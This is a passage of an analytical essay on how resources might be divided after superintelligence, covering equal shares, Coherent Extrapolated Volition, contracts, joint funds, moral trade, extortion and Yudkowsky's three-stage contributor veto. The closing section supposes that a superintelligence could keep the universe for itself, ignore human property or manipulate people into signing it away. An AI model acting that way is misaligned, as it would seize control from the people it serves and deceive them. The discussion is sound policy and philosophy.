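These results depend on people always wanting more simulations. The family in the quiet valley needs only a tiny part of its share, so it would put the rest toward any common good it cared about even slightly, without any scheme. Other people might devote a fixed fraction of their resources to good causes regardless of how much those resources could achieve, as many donors seem to do today. Joint action wouldn't change how much they spend. The loss from separate spending is therefore largest if most people have private aims that could use any amount of resources and also share some common aims. Nobody knows whether extrapolated volitions would fit that description.

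### Contracts that depend on other people signing

Owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough others sign too. If it requires everybody who values the common good to sign, nobody can benefit without contributing. But a single refusal, or a single mistake about what someone values, stops the project.

A lower threshold again tempts people to let others pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1 percent of a dollar of simulations. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to sign a contract that charges every signer $1 if at least 900 sign. Success is worth $9 to each person, so a signer gains $8 if their signature brings the total to exactly 900. If at least 900 others sign, the signer wastes $1. Signing and not signing have equal expected value when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract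 then succeeds only about 33 percent of the time.

The contract can still succeed if the gains are large enough. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1 percent of simulations, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at 0.001 percent, success would still give each person $900 of value for $1, but the chance of success falls to 0.001 percent.

Even if the contract pays signers a small sum when it fails, people can still hope it will succeed without them. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed, but accepts that one might work.

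Unlike an ordinary contract designer, an allocator that already knew everyone's extrapolated volition could offer a unanimous contract only to people who would gain from it, and they would all accept. Forethought thinks a version of this might work among perfectly rational people whose preferences are easy to read, but it points out that someone who expects the offer could still cheat by altering their own mind beforehand so that they no longer care about consensium. The allocator would leave them out, and they would keep their galaxy while others gave up resources for what they used to want. The allocator could promise to include everyone who had ever cared about consensium, but people might alter themselves before it made that promise.

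Contracts give a majority no power over a dissenter's share but can still make the dissenter's surroundings worse, because people who would have spent their galaxies on harmless simulations might pool them for something the dissenter hates. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers bad, and vast nature preserves, which it considers worthless but which would delight the ten people who wanted wild star systems.

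Some projects also need particular places. LawAI objects that dividing space among everyone would make deals harder to reach and let individual owners hold out for more. If a project needed 1,000 neighbouring star systems, the last owner to agree could demand most of the gain. Superintelligent negotiators could make deals easier to reach, but they couldn't remove that owner's power to refuse, which is the power the guarantee gives a dissenter. LawAI prefers medium-sized holdings, even if they go to whoever arrives first. That would make some projects easier but leave latecomers with no protection.

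### Taxes and a joint fund

Because voluntary schemes look fragile, Forethought favours wide ownership combined with a government that can tax people for common goods they vote for. It acknowledges that a minority might pay for things it doesn't care about while its own causes go unfunded.

The danger is greater if voters also set the tax rate. Suppose 900,000 of the million owners value consensium as before, and the other 100,000 value only their own simulations. The majority would vote to tax away everything, since this would raise their result from 1 to 1,000, and the dissenters would have nothing left.

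A joint fund could limit the damage. This is the weaker form of the guarantee described earlier, in which the joint part is reserved for common goods and no vote can enlarge it. The table compares a 10 percent fund with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Each of the 900,000 | Each of the 100,000 dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends alone | 1 | 1 |
| A contract that all 900,000 sign | 900 | 1 |
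| A tax that takes everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| A fund of 10 percent, spent on consensium | 100.9 | 0.9 |

The contract is the best arrangement for both groups together if it can work. The fund gives the majority about a hundred times what they would get alone and takes a tenth of a galaxy from each dissenter. It is a reasonable second choice, provided voters cannot change its size.

If a simple vote decides how to spend the fund, the majority still controls all of it. Letting each person direct an equal part would avoid this. Suppose the 100,000 dissenters shared a cause of their own, such as wild stars. Their part of the fund would keep 10,000 galaxies wild, and the majority's result would fall only from 100.9 to 90.9. Since nobody could spend the fund on private goods, people would have little temptation to leave shared causes for others to fund.

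But someone would have to decide what counts as a common good, and a majority could define its own causes as common and everyone else's as private. Requiring a fixed minimum number of supporters would be safer than requiring a majority. In the example with a million galaxies, a group of 1,000 supporters breaks even by switching together, so the allocator could accept any cause that the extrapolated volitions of at least 1,000 people favoured.

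Small groups may have good reason to fund their own causes even if they also share larger ones. Forethought imagines 10 billion people, of whom 1 billion are nationalists of one country. The nationalists value a unit of benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium, a good that everyone values, at 0.0001. If each nationalist gives one unit to the nation, the total is worth 10 million to each of them. If all 10 billion people each give one unit to consensium instead, the total is worth only 1 million to each nationalist. A rule that allowed only universally popular causes would therefore deprive the nationalists of most of what they could gain together.

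Forethought also describes a way to fund common goods without taxes or contracts. Under evidential decision theory, people treat their own choice as evidence about what others who reason similarly will choose. If the universe contains vast numbers of such beings beyond our reach, a person's choice to fund consensium, or to let others pay for it, is evidence that many of them choose the same. This approach would give the majority no power to tax anyone, but it works only if people accept this theory of choice and believe that distant strangers reason like them.

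### Trading on moral differences

People who share no cause can still gain by conceding what matters less to them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines such deals as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." In its main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more.

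Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

Equal shares would give every owner something to trade and a safe fallback if no deal appealed to them. A dissenter could offer part of a galaxy in exchange for changes in how the neighbours live, without having to win a vote. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests how large the gains from trade could be. If most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible, both could get nearly everything they want by giving the majority the Milky Way and the smaller group every other reachable galaxy.

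That works because the majority's aims are satiable. When two owners both want more without limit, they have to find a use of resources that suits both. Suppose each owns a galaxy, and one wants bliss while the other wants freedom. They might fill both galaxies with people who are blissful and free. Even if each owner got 99.999 percent of the value they could get from both galaxies, each would do at most about twice as well as alone. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that is nearly ideal for 100 different sets of values.

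Similar values can make a deal harder. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. Either could trade more easily with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than with the other.

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Paul has to know that Victoria really donates and that she wouldn't have donated anyway. Receipts can show only that she donates. Monitors that enforced contracts across space could check the donations, and an allocator that understood Victoria's mind might be able to tell whether she would have donated anyway.

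Ord also notes that a deal can make the world worse by the standards of people who weren't part of it. He expects the benefits to outweigh this if people of all views trade. That is less reassuring for a dissenter with unusual values, since few deals between other people would happen to promote those values.

### When an offer becomes a threat

If vegetarians pay people to stop eating meat, someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat to collect the money. Ord doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they believed were backfiring.

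Threats are harder to escape when each person's share is spent separately. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Bob's equal share doesn't protect him, because Alice can threaten him using only her own share. Suppose he considers a galaxy of mistreated animals 100 times as bad as his own galaxy is good. If she threatens to fill slightly more than 1 percent of her galaxy with mistreated animals, he would rather give up everything he owns than let her do it.

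Someone who cares only about their own share can't be threatened like this. People who care about strangers, animals or distant stars are most at risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may also be less willing to make threats. Over time, extortion could move resources from considerate owners to ruthless ones without anyone carrying out a threat.

A ban on cruelty would stop Alice if it covered animals. It wouldn't stop an owner who threatened to wreck a beautiful but lifeless galaxy unless an admirer paid. An allocator could ask what the owner would have done if the admirer didn't exist, and refuse to carry out any plan whose only purpose was to force a payment. This test would still let people build ugly cities because they liked them. But an owner could alter their own mind before the allocator examined it, so that they sincerely wanted the galaxy wrecked.

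Cooperation on common goods could also give extortionists a larger target, because members of a group with shared values all dread the same thing. Forethought doubts that this would leave the group worse off overall by its own standards, but thinks it could be bad for people who care mainly about preventing harm, since they would bear the risk of threats and gain less from the common goods. Little public research exists on such threats, partly because learning about them can encourage people to make them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could be worse than nothing.

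### Division as a hedge against moral error

Besides protecting minorities, separate spending may also benefit everyone if nobody knows which values are right. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that giving everyone a say guards against a mistaken moral theory taking control of everything. If a few uses of resources are astronomically better than the rest, the world is then likely to get at least some of the best ones.

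John's argument concerns having a say, but it applies even more directly to shares. Suppose the best use of a galaxy is worth 1,000, every other use is worth 1, and only 1 percent of people would choose the best. A majority vote would probably put every galaxy to an ordinary use, with an average value of 1. Under equal shares, the average would be:

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99

If 60 percent of people would choose the best use, however, majority rule would produce 1,000 and equal shares only 600.4. The case for equal shares therefore depends on how likely the majority is to be right. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that reflection leads 90 percent of people to the best use, and an 80 percent chance that it leads only 1 percent to it. Majority rule then has a slightly higher expected value, about 201 against 189 for equal shares, but it has an 80 percent chance of producing only 1,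 when equal shares would have produced about 11. Equal shares protect against that outcome but lower the average slightly, so someone who cared only about the average would choose majority rule.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right view. If one person in a million has it, 1,000 randomly chosen rulers would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a person, while 8 billion equal owners would include about 8,000. Those 8,000 would control only a millionth of the resources, though, so without trade their share would add much to the total value only if the best use of resources were at least hundreds of thousands of times better than the others.

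This assumes that people's values still differ after extrapolation, and that at least a few people end up with the right values and want to act on them. Dividing the resources doesn't help if everybody makes the same mistake or if everybody reaches the truth. People's errors must also differ, and they may not if the same AI advisers influenced everyone.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect people's goals to diverge widely. People agree today on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres will still be close, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who both decided that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of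 mind produce them most efficiently.

The same spread could be too wide. If each of 8 billion people ended up with a slightly different ideal, and only an exact match had much value, any one ideal would get an eight-billionth of the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that if there is an objectively correct morality, it might seem so alien that people who learned it would not want to follow it.

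Dividing resources also makes it more likely that someone will find the worst use of a galaxy. If 1 percent of owners chose something worth −1,000, they would cancel out the 1 percent who chose the best. Prohibitions could prevent that, but a mistaken majority might also use them to forbid the best uses. Forethought compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who thinks only pleasure matters might see as a ban on some of the best goods money can buy.

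A joint fund also reduces the insurance against moral error that separate shares provide, because everyone might fund the same mistake. If people pooled everything for consensium and it turned out to be worthless, no galaxy would be left for anyone who had seen the error. With a fund of 10 percent, 8 billion people would still decide separately how to spend the other 90 percent.

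## Should equal shares be fixed in advance or left to extrapolated humanity?

Somebody has to write an equal-share guarantee into the allocator's instructions before it starts. The designers could instead run CEV with no property rules and let extrapolated humanity decide whether to divide anything. People who knew more and had thought longer might choose equal division themselves if it is fair, and could avoid it if it is a mistake.

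### The case for leaving it open

Yudkowsky makes this argument about animals in the Arbital article, replying to people who think CEV should extrapolate the volitions of all mammals, not just humans. He says the designers could be wrong about how much mammals matter. If animals deserve a say, he argues, extrapolated humans will realise this and give them one. If extrapolated humans wouldn't give animals a say, building one in could make an error permanent. He adds that the animals' extrapolated wishes might be appalling, and imagines them outvoting humanity and choosing a world in which today's animals become God-Emperors and rule over other animals that suffer.

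The same argument applies to shares. R/N is a guess by people who haven't thought about it for long, and they still disagree about whom to count and how to treat children and copies. Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence, given that they might have programmed it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Equal shares could also have gone wrong, because an Athenian assembly that divided the universe equally among its citizens would have left out slaves and foreigners, and probably thought the result fair.

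Abundance might also make extrapolated humanity generous without a rule requiring it. One participant in the forum discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that people's selfish wishes mostly concern their own lives. If so, a majority could leave 1 percent of the stars to 1 percent of the people and hardly notice.

### Why the majority shouldn't be able to decline

Fixing equal shares in advance matters mainly if extrapolated humanity would not choose them. Dissenters would then need the guarantee, but leaving the decision to extrapolated humanity would let the majority decline it.

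Yudkowsky replies that if extrapolated humans wouldn't protect animals, protecting them wasn't right. This reply works poorly against a dissenter, because on Yudkowsky's own theory, what is right for each person depends on that person's extrapolated volition. If a majority refused to divide the stars equally, that would show equal division was wrong by the majority's standards, but it could still be right by the dissenter's.

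He also admits that his first two arguments, taken alone, would go too far, because they would support extrapolating only the AI's builders and letting their wiser selves decide whether to include anyone else. The builders might be wrong to extrapolate everyone else, and everyone else's wishes might contain some horror.

A third argument blocks this conclusion. The builders want to be fair and to avoid a fight over who rules the world. Animals don't sponsor the project and won't get angry at people who seem to be seizing power, but living humans might. CEV therefore fixes one kind of equality in advance by giving every living person's volition equal weight. By this argument, living dissenters have a much better claim to built-in protection than animals do.

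Fixing equal shares in advance still risks a permanent mistake, but the size of the risk depends on the mistake. Suppose 99 percent of people conclude after extrapolation that equal division was foolish. If they can overcome the difficulties of joint funding, they can pool their shares and run 99 percent of the universe as they would have run all of it. They can also give resources to beings that the rule wrongly left out. A rule that wrongly gave shares to a trillion copies of one person would be much harder to correct, because the copies could refuse to give them back.

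The weaker form of the guarantee would be a sensible compromise. It would give each person a minimum share that only they can waive and leave the rest to extrapolated humanity.

### Yudkowsky's three-stage check

Yudkowsky suggests a different safeguard for the "selfish bastards" problem, in which most of extrapolated humanity would accept cruelty to artificial people. It gives the project's contributors a veto, in up to three stages:

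1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth as though nobody would check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI removes that worry, so that the check can't influence what it is checking. The AI then extrapolates the contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed, and their combined volition accepts or rejects everyone's result. It can't edit the result. If it accepts, the AI carries the result out.
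2. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' volition then accepts or rejects this fallback.
3. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely. The builders rethink the project or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

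The AI also removes any thought that the contributors could get a better deal by rejecting the result and waiting for the next stage. They have to judge whether the result is "too horrible to be allowed", even if they would have preferred something else.

Yudkowsky sees some poetic justice in the second stage, because people who think it's acceptable to ignore others when they have the power can't easily complain when the builders ignore that part of them. He defends the shutdown by saying that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

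The builders could look at the result, but that would tempt them to replace it with whatever they wanted. Ancient Greek builders, for example, might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. But if they refused on principle to look, they might miss a fault that turned the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look and signal only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off after a "stop" so that no other information gets out. The three-stage check relies instead on the contributors' extrapolated judgment, so a flaw in the extrapolation method could corrupt both the result and the check.

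The check and equal shares protect different people:

| Who is at risk | Three-stage check | Equal shares fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A dissenter who took no part in the project | Protected only if the contributors find the result intolerable | Keeps R/N |
| A contributor who dissents | Has some influence over the veto, but other contributors may outweigh it | Keeps R/N |
| Artificial people without shares | Protected if the contributors care enough about them | Need a separate ban on cruelty |
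| A person who would ignore everyone else if given power | May lose influence in the second stage | Keeps R/N, subject to the bans |

The check works much better in the case Yudkowsky designed it for. If 90 percent of people wanted to be cruel to artificial people, equal shares without prohibitions would give them 90 percent of the universe to do it in, while the contributors could stop all of that cruelty.

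It does worse when the majority means well. Suppose a million farmers belong to a strict religious sect and had nothing to do with building the AI. After extrapolation, most people want to move the farmers to a way of life the majority considers better. The contributors might agree, or might think the sect's disappearance sad but tolerable. Even if the contributors objected, the second stage wouldn't help, because it removes indifference to other people, and this majority cares about the farmers. Equal shares would give the sect one eight-thousandth of all resources whatever anyone thought of it.

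Designers could combine equal shares with a contributors' veto, but they would have to decide which takes priority. If the contributors could shut down the AI because they disliked how people would use their shares, everyone's share would depend on the contributors' approval. Restricting the veto to the jointly controlled part would prevent that, but it would also stop the contributors from vetoing cruelty within someone's share.

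### Is equality a natural point of agreement?

Yudkowsky thinks that extrapolating every living person equally is a Schelling point, an option that people tend to settle on because it stands out, even if they can't negotiate.

He compares CEV to an agreement between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's number, and a number halfway between would satisfy neither. But they could agree to build an AI that works out the answer from evidence. People who disagree about the future might likewise agree on a method, especially before they know its result.

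He also imagines Alice asking Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support an AI that follows her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. They have little reason to agree unless her wishes are closer to theirs, and in that case they might as well extrapolate everyone. A similar argument favours equal shares, because Alice would struggle to persuade the others that she should get two galaxies for every one they get.

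A commenter on the Arbital article used the same names to argue the opposite. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, but Bob wants to include every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to reflect people's current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought there were many other plausible proposals, and that none stood out enough to end the argument.

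These choices would greatly change the shares. More than 100 billion people have probably lived, so Dennis's rule would cut each living person's share from 250 billion stars to less than 20 billion. If wealth measured influence, Carol's rule would give nearly half of everything to the richest 1.5 percent.

The commenter also questioned whether equal weight would prevent a conflict over AI. The obvious way to prevent one is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight would give almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator a reason to break it, because it would greatly reduce the influence they already have. These are also the people best placed to obstruct the project.

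An investor might have a one-in-1,000 chance of controlling the whole universe if there is no agreement. If one galaxy would satisfy all the investor's wishes, an equal share is far better than that gamble. But if the investor values resources in proportion to their amount, without limit, the gamble is worth as much as eight million equal shares. Even if the struggle for control had a 90 percent chance of destroying everything before anyone could win, the gamble would still be worth 800,000 shares.

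A smaller guarantee could help. If the allocator divided only a fifth of all resources equally, every living person would still get 50 billion stars, and the other four-fifths could go toward a deal with people like the investor. That would be unfair by Ackerman's standard, but dissenters would keep a definite minimum.

Yudkowsky told the commenter that he doubted his answer would satisfy them, and pointed to two new parts of the article, one on the "selfish bastards" problem and one on whom to include. In the second, he argues that "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. Dead people, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object to being left out, and extrapolated humanity can include them later if a supermajority thinks that would be fair. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes can't object now either, but they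 will live in the future that the AI creates. Their relatives might take offence if the builders ignored them, and excluding them would complicate the boundary.

This is a reasonable answer to Dennis, but not to Carol, who is alive and can cause more trouble than a child in an uncontacted tribe. She has a good argument for extra weight if the aim is to satisfy people who could obstruct the project, but not if the aim is to treat people decently. In the second case, though, equality rests on a moral argument and not just on being easy to agree on. The commenter doubted that decency settles the matter either. A dictator who wanted to be fair could redistribute everything equally among the living or leave existing property alone, and people could justifiably object to both.

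Equal shares have a practical advantage, because anyone can understand "one share per living person" and notice if somebody gets two. People would argue over every number in a formula based on influence. Carol would also lose less if unclaimed stars were divided than if existing property were, since she could keep her houses and companies and would give up only her hope of owning far more of the universe than other people. Most of humanity could therefore plausibly agree on equal shares, but the agreement probably wouldn't hold against a few people who expected to win everything.

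### Promise early or decide late?

People have a good reason to agree on a minimum share before anyone extrapolates humanity's volition, because nobody yet knows who the dissenters will be. A religious conservative and a radical atheist can each fear ending up in the minority. Once the results are known, the majority has much less reason to offer protection. The argument about wealth depends less on timing, since Carol already knows she is rich.

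An early promise could also reduce the scramble for advantage that *AI 2040* warns about. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to countries. If the United States could credibly promise to share power and benefits, and both sides could verify compliance, China might let it lead the development of superintelligence instead of racing. The United States would gain too, because 80 percent of enormous benefits is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of them and a 20 percent chance of nothing. This argument is persuasive for a country that mainly wants safety and prosperity, but less so for one with unlimited aims.

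In the same essay, Forethought recommends delaying decisions about how to use space, for two reasons. A country or company that grabbed resources in the solar system could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance, because the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Also, nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the first allocation could shape the future for a very long time.

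Governments could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. A rule could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Forethought suggests that new space laws include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science. It expects little resistance to such a clause now, partly because few of the people involved think rapid settlement is likely within 10 to 30 years. It presents these ideas as unvetted starting points, some of which may turn out to be bad.

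At the rate galaxies drift out of reach, each person would lose only about 5,000 of their 250 billion stars by waiting a century. The harder problem is stopping anyone from leaving early, since one company that ignored the delay could claim a great deal while everyone else waited.

Where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the use of space resources and the rights of AIs, Forethought favours commitments that expire unless renewed. Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

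An expiring guarantee would be risky for dissenters, because a hostile majority could wait for it to lapse. The guarantee would be worth little if the majority could then divide the stars as it liked. But the majority would have a reason to renew it if nobody could settle anything new until everyone's minimum was back in force.

People could therefore promise every living person a minimum share now, and decide later how to measure it, whether owners may sell it and how to provide for newcomers. The promise would still have to be specific enough to enforce, such as "at least one quadrillionth of all usable matter". A promise of "a fair portion of space" would let whoever interpreted it decide how much each person gets.

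### Would a superintelligence honour the promise?

The forum essay on owning galaxies argues that property rights depend on power, since they are entries in government databases that people with enough power already ignore. The Spanish, who had better weapons, took the Aztecs' gold. On this view, a superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself would have no reason to honor a document that gave it to humans. Even an AI that nominally respected contracts could persuade people to sign away everything they owned. Several AIs might respect one another's property, as countries respect treaties, without respecting humans' property.

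If this objection is right, an early promise of equal shares would fail, but so would a promise to follow CEV or to respect the property of the rich. Both sides of the argument over fixed shares assume that the allocator would carry out its instructions. The objection challenges that assumption, but it doesn't show that another division would be fairer.

*CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that the proposal will almost certainly never be carried out, because power politics, economics and natural selection shape the world more than moral philosophers do. If so, leaving the division of resources to extrapolated humanity would mean leaving it to whoever controlled the AI. A short rule about shares might have a better chance, since a government could adopt it without accepting the rest of the proposal.

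One reader of the galaxies essay thought property might survive if an AI learned to follow its company's written instructions in the spirit the company intended, because the company and government would then probably keep much of the existing order, including money. In that case the AI would enforce equal shares only if someone had put them in its instructions, and many of the people best placed to do so would stand to lose from it.

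The essay also argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. That is a problem for Carol's claim, which depends on her present fortune. An equal share depends only on being a claimant, so an AI could discard every property record and still have a reason to grant it.
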